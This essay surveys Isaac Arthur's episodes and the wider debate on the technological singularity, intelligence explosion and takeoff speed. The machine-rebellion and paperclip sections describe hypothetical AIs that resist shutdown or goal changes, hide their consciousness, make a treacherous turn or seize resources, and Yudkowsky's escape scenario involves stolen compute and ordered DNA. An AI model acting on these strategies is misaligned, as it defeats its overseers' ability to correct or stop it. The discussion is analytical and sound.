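# Isaac Arthur on the technological singularity and the intelligence explosion

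## Isaac Arthur's channel and the singularity idea before 2016

Isaac Arthur is an American futurist who writes and narrates Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), a YouTube channel and podcast about the far future. One of its recurring subjects is the technological singularity, a hypothetical time when technology changes so fast, usually because of superhuman intelligence, that earlier expectations fail. Since 2016 Arthur has discussed several times whether self-improving AI could quickly become far more intelligent than humans, and he doubts this would happen suddenly.

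Arthur graduated top of his class in physics at Kent State University in Ohio and started the channel in 2014. He releases a new episode every Thursday, usually about half an hour long. The National Space Society's *Isaac Arthur*, a profile from about 2021, lists half a million subscribers and 250 episodes, on subjects from terraforming and giant structures in space to cybernetics and AI. The society, which promotes the settlement of space, elected Arthur its president in 2023.

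According to its website, the channel Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur limits its speculation to what present-day science allows, however strange the subject. In practice, this involves a good deal of thermodynamics and economics. The singularity is hard to discuss this way because, in one well-known version of the idea, nobody today can say anything reliable about what lies beyond it.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of work. An intelligence explosion happens if that process sustains itself and quickly leads to superintelligence. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes many years.

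### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during and after the Second World War, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" then follows, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem.

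The most quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

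The first step is close to true by definition. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than itself, since it is their best design. But the improvements might shrink. A machine might design a successor one percent better, which designs another only half a percent better, and so on, until the series stalls a little above where it began. Good had no premise that excluded this. The closest the 1965 paper comes is a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for this guess.

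Good also thought the machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. His guess about its design has held up better. He thought it would be a very large artificial neural network with great facility in language, and that it would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement. He suggested that its value to the world would be a "megakeynes", a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

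### Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its usual name and shifted the emphasis from the explosion itself to what people could know about it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he argued for this by analogy. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be to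 people as people are to animals. Vinge then separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. Strong superhumanity is the better argument for unpredictability, since a human mind that merely runs fast might still want recognisably human things.

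Vinge was less dogmatic than this summary makes him sound. He thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, and doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would hold a superhuman machine. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen: in the early 2000s the growth of computing power would level off, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and nothing would ever "wake up". In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), the singularity was one scenario in a list. Although he held that nobody could foresee the future after the singularity, he wrote a good deal in the 1993 paper about what strongly superhuman minds would be like, including how they would copy and merge pieces of themselves.

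The inventor Ray Kurzweil's central claim is that technological progress is exponential. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, attributed this to a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next. He estimated that the power of information technology doubles about every year and that the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new technical approaches doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the speed reached by its end, the second rate gives the twenty-first century 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, close to Kurzweil's own figure of about 20,000. In questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful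 than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain to link neurons to computers and the nonbiological part of each mind to become dominant, so that the machines of the future would in that sense still be human.

The trend lines support the date less than they appear to. The forecasting project AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt human society. AI Impacts also pointed out that it is unclear why a billionfold increase should be the threshold, or why the changes Kurzweil forecast for the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, it marks the point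 at which a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. The function 1/x does this as x approaches zero, but an exponential curve is finite at every date. Kurzweil accepted that, strictly speaking, his singularity contains no discontinuity, and it would look like a rupture only to people who had not merged with the machines.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long the takeoff would last. He defined the speed of improvement as optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Human researchers supply the effort until a "crossover", after which most of it comes from the AI and every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. *Superintelligence 6*, part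 of a reading guide to the book, reports that he therefore judged a fast or medium takeoff likely without ruling out a slow one, though it does not accept his argument. *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog essay on the book, gives his scale, which is stricter than the usual one, as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one and decades for a slow one. A fast takeoff would be dangerous because the first system to get through it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react, and Bostrom thought that systems with very different goals would want much the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

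Much depends on recalcitrance, and the case that it would be low is the weaker half of the argument. Bostrom suggested that if a single missing insight were holding up human-level AI, the system that finally had it might jump from well below the human level to well above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that this is grossly implausible, given the slow but steady progress of AI research over sixty years and the many parts that make up human intelligence. Bostrom had another reason to expect AI to pass quickly through the human range, because that range may be narrow. The distance from a village idiot to Einstein could be smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

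Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, returned to the gap in Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He took the key issue to be the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from using its improvements to improve itself. He compared this with a pile of uranium, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. If returns are low, the process fizzles; if they are moderate, AI gradually speeds up the world economy; and if they are high, an intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky argued that returns would be high. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People also developed agriculture,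 science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, both of which an AI could do to itself.

Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His scenario also needs early gains that an AI can collect quickly, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Forethought's later *Three types of intelligence explosion* makes that condition explicit. It separates an explosion that runs on software alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well, where the delays are longest. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is more reserved about the outcome than his reputation suggests. He wrote that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and that a sudden takeoff is neither necessarily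 bad nor inevitably good. In his view, though, nobody knew how to give an AI the right goals, and by 2023 he was arguing in public that a superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

### Separate claims under one name

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing different theories into "Singularity paste". He distinguished accelerating change, which Kurzweil advocated, from Vinge's event horizon and from the intelligence explosion described by Good and himself. The three theories support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's curve for computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge by assuming that the future is predictable. They also contradict Good by assuming that the curve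 will not bend sharply upward once fast machines take over the research.

The strong form of unpredictability is the easiest to doubt. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win and be certain that no piece will move outside the board. A superintelligence would likewise have to work with finite energy and signals no faster than light, and Arthur's kind of futurism depends on such limits. Even Kurzweil found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the event horizon.

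Acceleration is also possible without an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, and concluded that it could double in size within months. Yudkowsky noted that nothing in that model is smarter than an existing human. An explosion could begin gradually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has called one very likely while predicting a slow takeoff.

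A fourth claim, that superintelligence would be dangerous, is independent of the other three. A superintelligence that took forty years to build could still have goals that are disastrous for people, although they would have far longer to notice and correct them. One that appeared suddenly might do no harm if its goals were good. In his first episode on the subject in 2016, Arthur argued that each round of self-improvement would yield less than the one before. This is a reason to reject the intelligence explosion, but it does little to undermine Kurzweil's acceleration and does not show that a slowly built superintelligence would be safe.

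## 2016: the first singularity episode and the argument from diminishing returns

In *Technological Singularity*, an episode released on 8 September, Arthur (2016) summed up the singularity as "an accelerated rush in processing speed improvements culminating in a super-mind" and promised to look at some misconceptions about it.

Critics have disputed all four steps of the usual argument for a singularity: computers keep getting faster, one of them eventually becomes smarter than a human, that machine designs a smarter machine, and the cycle repeats until people are far behind.

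Computers have kept getting faster, but speeding them up has become harder and more expensive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars and that densely packed transistors need more energy than a circuit can easily carry without overheating. Many of the forecasters he cites expect Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. The end of Moore's law would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it, since people can also build more chips.

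It is also unclear how much intelligence the extra transistors add. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, and Thorstad expects many readers to balk at saying that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The step from a smart machine to a smarter one depends on the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers argued for it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Although the gap in their abilities was fairly small, Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability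 differ. Turing also worked at the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so his success is poor evidence about much later rounds of improvement.

A version of this cycle has been running for decades. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, borrows an example from the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design microprocessors, which then speed up the computers they use for the next design. This has produced continued growth but hardly an abrupt explosion. A believer in the explosion can reply that the loop runs at a human pace because people still do much of the work in each round, and that it would run faster once machines did all of it. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

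### What the growth formula allows

Bostrom's account of takeoff can be written as a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimization power applied to it, and R is its recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the formula becomes dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential, and if recalcitrance rises, growth is slower.

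A toy model, dI/dt = I^p, covers all these cases by varying p. If intelligence, I, starts at 1, one unit of time is how long the AI would need, at its starting rate of improvement, to gain as much intelligence as it began with. When p is 1, the solution is I = e^t, and for any other p it is I = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)).

| p | Effort needed for one more unit of intelligence | Intelligence at time 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
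|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | rises as I² | 4.6 | about 500,000 |
| 0 | rises as I | 11 | 999 |
| 0.5 | rises as √I | 36 | about 61 |
| 0.9 | rises as I^0.1 | 1,024 | about 10 |
| 1 | stays constant | about 22,000 | about 7 |
| 2 | falls as 1/I | infinite from time 1 | just under 1 |

Every row above the p = 1 row shows diminishing returns, yet the outcomes range from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain. A sceptic therefore has to show that improvement gets harder fast enough, not just that it gets harder. The starting speed also matters. If one unit of time is a year, an AI with p = 0.5 needs about 61 years to become a thousand times more intelligent, but if the unit is a month, it needs about five years.

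None of the curves levels off, even at p = −1. A series in which each gain is half the one before does level off, but its diminishing returns are harsher than any in the table. Any p above 1 gives an infinite result in finite time (at time 10 for p = 1.1), which means the model no longer describes anything real. A real mind presumably has some upper limit, but nobody knows what it is. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a popular talk, allows that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. If the limit is only twice human intelligence, the value of p hardly matters.

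In Bostrom's own model, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which corresponds to p = 2. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom justified the assumption with Moore's law. If roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, then the effort needed to add each unit of capacity must have fallen in inverse proportion to the capacity already there.

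### Harder ideas

The effort was not constant, and Thorstad's case is most detailed on this point. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught live in the shallows and bite at anything, while the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than sixty percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by fifteen percent. In semiconductors, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity dropped eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over those years only because companies put in more labour and capital.

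Thorstad does not think that AIs doing research would escape diminishing returns. He grants that part of the decline comes from having to master a growing stock of knowledge, which machines do well. But the easier discoveries also tend to be made first, which leaves harder ones for any researcher, human or machine.

The eighteen-fold figure damages Bostrom's model less than it seems to, because it measures the effort needed for each doubling, while recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added unit. Forty-three years of two-year doublings multiply capacity by about three million. A doubling at the end of the period therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000, which is a smaller fall than Bostrom assumed. In the toy model, if research effort had grown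 in step with chip capacity, these numbers would give a p of about 1.8, well within the explosive range. No explosion followed because human researchers did the work, and their number grew far more slowly than the capacity of their chips.

Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law is that chip capacity isn't intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five tasks that rely heavily on computing: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, an AI needs exponentially growing hardware just to improve at a steady pace, and faster growth in intelligence needs hardware to grow faster still. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name another performance measure that does grow exponentially,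 and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one.

Growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. In chess ratings, every 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in that ratio. Similarly, p in the toy model has no definite value until someone specifies what I measures. Thorstad reasonably asks defenders of the singularity to define intelligence in a way that makes their growth claims true, but the sceptic's claim of linear growth also needs a scale.

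His objections to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are stronger. Bostrom suggested that once engineers had a working computer copy of a human brain, they could simplify it to run faster. They could also train an AI on a huge body of text, such as the Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees no reason why it should produce a superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. However, no single person has read more than a small fraction of it, so a machine that had read much more could have some advantage. Bostrom conceded that improvements to a copied brain might soon run into diminishing returns.

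Thorstad's argument is stronger against a large intelligence explosion than a small one. Like the hypothesis's advocates, he holds that an explosion must produce a machine two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Even a mild decline in research productivity compounds into a large slowdown over many rounds of self-improvement. Over a few rounds it may not, and he allows that it might not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An AI five times as capable as the best human researchers would fall well short of that threshold, but its arrival would still be a very large event. He also places the burden of proof on believers, arguing that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, without trying to show that one is physically impossible.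 That is a good reason for low confidence in the hypothesis, but it hardly supports his remark that its falsity should be uncontroversial.

### Bottlenecks

Improving an AI takes more than ideas. Thorstad borrows a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. For AI, the last tenth might be mining materials, building chip plants, or generating and distributing electricity. Software might also have a part that can't be sped up, if some widely used algorithm is already close to the best possible.

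He writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports only the weaker conclusion that a bottleneck limits the explosion's speed. In this example, research could still go ten times as fast as before, so a decade of it would take a year. That is far too slow for Bostrom's fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days, but it would fit his moderate takeoff, which takes months to years.

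Eleven years before Thorstad's paper, Yudkowsky used an example from physics to show how much a small slow component can matter. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Because the reaction could not sustain itself without these late neutrons, it doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi had time to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor to define his own scenario, not as evidence about AI. In his terms, an AI is "prompt critical" if it can keep improving itself without waiting for new chip factories.

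He also answered the objection that factories would hold it up anyway. He argued that an intelligent agent looks for a way round an obstacle, unlike uranium when someone inserts a control rod. In his scenario, by the time the AI has used up the quick gains from software and borrowed computers, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories that make faster processors. The general point about agents is sound, but some bottlenecks may have no way round them. The scenario is also a chain of guesses, and if the proteins fail to work the first time, each new attempt takes another three days.

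### Extrapolating the trend

Kurzweil's argument bypasses most of this because he reasons from the curve itself. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treats an exponential trend in technological progress as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and he expects AI to match the full range of human abilities by 2029. Someone who expects diminishing returns can accept all his curves for the past but disagree about what kept them going. If chip capacity doubled on schedule because companies kept enlarging their research effort, the doubling will last only as long as someone keeps enlarging it, which the curve alone doesn't guarantee.

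Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known model published in 1960, it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a reason to be wary of extrapolating growth trends, but it doesn't show which trends will slow or when. AI might supply the extra research effort that human populations no longer can, in which case the trend could continue or even steepen.

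Steady exponential growth is also slower than the word "exponential" suggests. At two percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take twenty years, long enough for people to see it coming. Kurzweil's acceleration and Bostrom's fast takeoff are therefore very different forecasts, and evidence for the first only weakly supports the second.

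Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the technology itself. The dispute over Moore's law fits that description quite well. Bostrom and Thorstad look at the same fifty years of chip development, but Bostrom sees progress getting easier and Thorstad sees it getting harder.

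### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns on a different history, the evolution of the human brain, which did not slow down anything like tenfold from one stage to the next. If selection pressure was roughly constant over that time, recalcitrance stayed fairly flat, and an AI improving itself under those conditions would have a p of about 1.

This is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty, but much weaker evidence against a gentle one, since a twofold rise would fit the fossils too. It also covers only one part of the curve, which is Thorstad's objection to the Turing example. And natural selection works by trial and error, through small changes to existing bodies, so what evolved easily may be hard to engineer, and vice versa.

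The other half of Yudkowsky's argument, that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a better mind as people never could, bears more directly on the falling productivity of research. The figures for drugs, crops and chips all come from research by people, whose brains stayed much the same while the problems got harder. They show how quickly discoveries become harder to make, but not what happens when each discovery improves the researcher, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is right that smarter researchers would still face harder problems. The quantity p measures which would grow faster, the researchers' intelligence or the difficulty of the problems, and neither the fossils nor the research budgets settle it.

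### The argument from computational complexity

Yudkowsky also stated the case against his own view. For many tasks in computer science, a steady gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power, so an AI that worked on improving itself would gain only the logarithm of what it put in, and the process would fizzle out almost at once. Naam has made a similar argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the intelligence aimed at, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence.

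The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replied to Naam and to Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Naam's AI could do better than 70 percent by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and an AI that needs more for its next improvement can try to get more. Results in complexity theory usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but an agent in the real world can often settle for an approximate solution. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

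Gwern's chess example was not a reply to Thorstad, but it also bears on Thorstad's linear trends, because it shows that a modest lead in performance can make victory nearly certain when two sides compete repeatedly. The best chess program of 2016 had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. The gap is 17 percent of Carlsen's rating, yet it gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game and about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match.

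Returns to neurons also seem to have diminished from flies to humans. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse 71 million, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times smarter. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not as good at catching mice as one might expect. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and took over the planet despite the diminishing returns. Gwern concludes that an intelligence explosion need not go on forever to matter, because the improvements will stop somewhere above the human level.

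This is a strong reply to the claim that diminishing returns would keep AI weak, but it is much less effective against the claim that they would slow its development. The step from a cat's intelligence to a human's had huge consequences, but it took evolution millions of years. A lead in chess ratings is also just as decisive however long it takes to build, and programmers needed decades to build theirs.

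## From 2017: machine rebellion, giant minds and physical limits

In *Machine Rebellion*, released by Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur on 30 November 2017, Arthur considered how a superintelligence would treat people and sorted common fears of AI into those that might be valid and those that might not. A May 2021 blog post from Science Fiction Online, also titled *Machine rebellion*, appears to reproduce the script.

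His main example is Skynet, the American defence computer in the *Terminator* films. It becomes conscious, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war in self-defence. Arthur objects that a shutoff switch would need about a second to work, or a minute if two people had to turn keys, while intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive. He adds that a team able to build such a machine would have thought of obvious safeguards, any one of which would have prevented the war. He doesn't rule out an AI emerging by accident without anyone noticing, but he compares it to Bigfoot shaking hands at a convention of Bigfoot hunters without being recognised.

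### Why a machine might hesitate

Arthur's case for calm rests mostly on what the machine could not know. If its makers' security looked weak, it would have to ask whether they were fools or were pretending to be, with better safeguards hidden behind the weak ones. It would know that they could build minds and that they controlled everything it saw and heard, so its whole world might be a simulation built to test it. The test might continue until it had voluntarily given up the power to kill everyone. It would also have to consider that older alien civilisations might regard a machine that had exterminated its makers as a threat.

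Arthur gives such a machine three options: attack, pretend not to be conscious while it learns more, or negotiate. To negotiate, it could offer plans for a fusion reactor, encrypted so that they would delete themselves if the machine stopped sending a code. If the offer failed, the machine would be in much less danger than after a failed attempt at genocide.

Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in *Superintelligence*, which he called "anthropic capture". He thought doubt about whether it was in a simulation might restrain even an AI that already had the advantage. But he also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Arthur comes close to this idea when he says that a machine in hiding improves its position the longer it waits, though its makers become more likely to notice. He adds that it is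 effectively immortal and can be patient. His argument is therefore stronger against an early attack than a late one.

Whether a machine attacks also depends on its goal. A machine whose only goal is to survive will cooperate if that gives it a 99 percent chance of survival and attacking gives it 60 percent. But suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and cooperating guarantees it one factory while winning would give it a million. Attacking then yields more factories on average whenever the chance of victory is above one in a million. The machine would be more cautious if it valued the millionth factory less than the first, but uncertainty about winning is not always enough to prevent an attack.

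### Intelligence and goals

Arthur also questions why people expect a superintelligent machine to be cold. A machine that taught itself would take the lazy path of studying what humans already know, and he sees no reason it would learn astronomy and mathematics but skip ethics, psychology and poetry. He expects any high intelligence to develop something like emotions.

The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A historian can know a religion thoroughly without believing it, and a machine might know exactly what people consider cruel and not care. It might even use that knowledge to manipulate them. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, so Arthur may still be right that a machine trained on human writing would usually pick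 up some human concerns.

Arthur does accept that such minds are possible. He imagines a mining robot that attacks the gold-mining robots because people value gold more than the ore it was built to find. He calls its core motivation "perpendicular", or orthogonal, to ours. He describes three ways to make an AI: letting it learn everything for itself, programming it completely, or copying a human mind. He considers the first the most dangerous, because the result could be stranger than aliens, who presumably evolved. He expects most real AIs to combine these methods. A machine that learns mainly from human writing partly fits the type he considers most dangerous, but he also expects such a machine to find ethics and poetry interesting. His reassurance is therefore less firm than it sounds in the Skynet discussion.

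Some of the dangers in the episode don't involve superintelligence. Someone could reprogram an automated system that protects a population so that it no longer counts some of those people as citizens, and the system would then expel or kill them. It would not need to be conscious, let alone smarter than its makers.

### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom used the paperclip example, a thought experiment about a machine with a harmless-looking goal, in a 2003 paper. In *The Paperclip Maximizer*, an episode released on 1 September, Arthur and Warburton (2019) used it to introduce instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

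If a factory owner told a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as it could, the AI would try to acquire more metal and energy. It would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't make any paperclips. It would also resist having its goal changed, because a future version designed to make staples would make fewer paperclips. An AI told to plant as many trees as possible would have the same reasons to gather energy and protect itself, and the two would eventually come into conflict over land. Arun points out in *Let's make paperclips!* that the machine need not hate humanity or consciously seek power. People are in danger because they use resources it could turn into paperclips, and because they might switch it off.

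Becoming more intelligent is another of these shared means. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy listed it alongside gaining energy and learning about one's surroundings, and concluded that a very intelligent system would by default disempower any other intelligent beings in its way. The usefulness of intelligence gives almost any capable AI a motive for recursive self-improvement, whatever its makers designed it to do. But the motive does not provide the ability, and even a strongly motivated AI will improve slowly if each improvement is much harder than the last.

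Bostrom argued that even an AI with a limited goal might not stop once it had met it. If the goal were to make only a hundred paperclips, the AI might never be completely certain it had made the right number, and might go on using resources to count them again. Its designers could tell it to stop at 99 percent confidence, but they would have to think of that beforehand, and find similar loopholes in every other goal.

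### A decisive lead

Bostrom's worst case also requires a single AI to pull so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Brown University (2015) published an op-ed that retold his scenario as a play, with a single superintelligence outcompeting humanity in the last act.

Whether one AI could get that far ahead depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the capability of both AIs doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If it doubles every two years, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. A lead of that length would be decisive in a takeoff that took weeks, but perhaps not in one that took forty years. Rivals may also catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, but a fast takeoff would not leave them enough time.

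If Arthur is right to doubt a sudden takeoff, this part of Bostrom's argument is weakened most, because the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not depend on speed. In *Machine Rebellion*, Arthur imagines a war between machines with conflicting goals, such as a paperclip maximizer and one whose goal is to make every world habitable. With no single winner, people might be able to play one side off against another, but they might also lose everything to machines fighting over the same matter.

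Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued on Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that people could not control a superintelligence and would have to make sure it was aligned, meaning it had the right goals. A slow takeoff would give them more time to do so. Arthur's hidden safeguards might also help during that time, while the machines were still weak enough for the safeguards to work.

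### Whether a singularity must come

Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur returned to the singularity itself in *Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable?* The channel lists it between episodes whose sponsor codes suggest dates of January 2021 and May 2023. Its description begins with the fear that a superintelligent mind might emerge after generations of accelerating improvement in computers. Arthur took up the question again in a chapter of the 2025 episode *After the Singularity*.

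Calling the singularity "inevitable" can mean that the trend guarantees it, as Kurzweil believes, or that nobody could stop people from pursuing it. Vinge made the second argument in 1993. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only let another get there first.

History offers some support for this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. But nobody is known to have produced a cloned human baby in the decades since Dolly the sheep, so societies can leave a technology alone, at least when it promises no great advantage over rivals. AI does promise such an advantage, which makes Vinge's argument fairly strong as an account of motives. It still depends on its "if", because competition can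 keep people trying without making an intelligence explosion possible, and even an inevitable singularity could take a century.

### How large a mind could get

The channel covered very large minds before its first episode on the singularity. *Megastructures 10* (Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, June 2016) described the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells around a star that would turn the star into a giant computer. In *Jupiter Brains & Mega Minds*, released on 31 August, Arthur (2025) asked how big superintelligent beings could get, what they would think about and whether a person might become one. The credits label it the "2025 Extended Edition", so there was an earlier version. According to the description, advances in AI and in augmenting human minds may soon bring such beings about. This is compatible with doubting a sudden takeoff, since they could arrive soon but gradually.

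A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a giant planet. The description gives no figures for one, but known physics sets some limits.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. To erase a bit is to reset it to a standard value, so that nobody can recover what it was before. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, which matches the figure of 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg that Centauri Dreams gives. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.) The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for some 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

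The brain has very roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each passed on one signal a second, and a computer needed a thousand erasures to imitate each signal, 20 watts would run about 70,000 brains at Landauer's limit.

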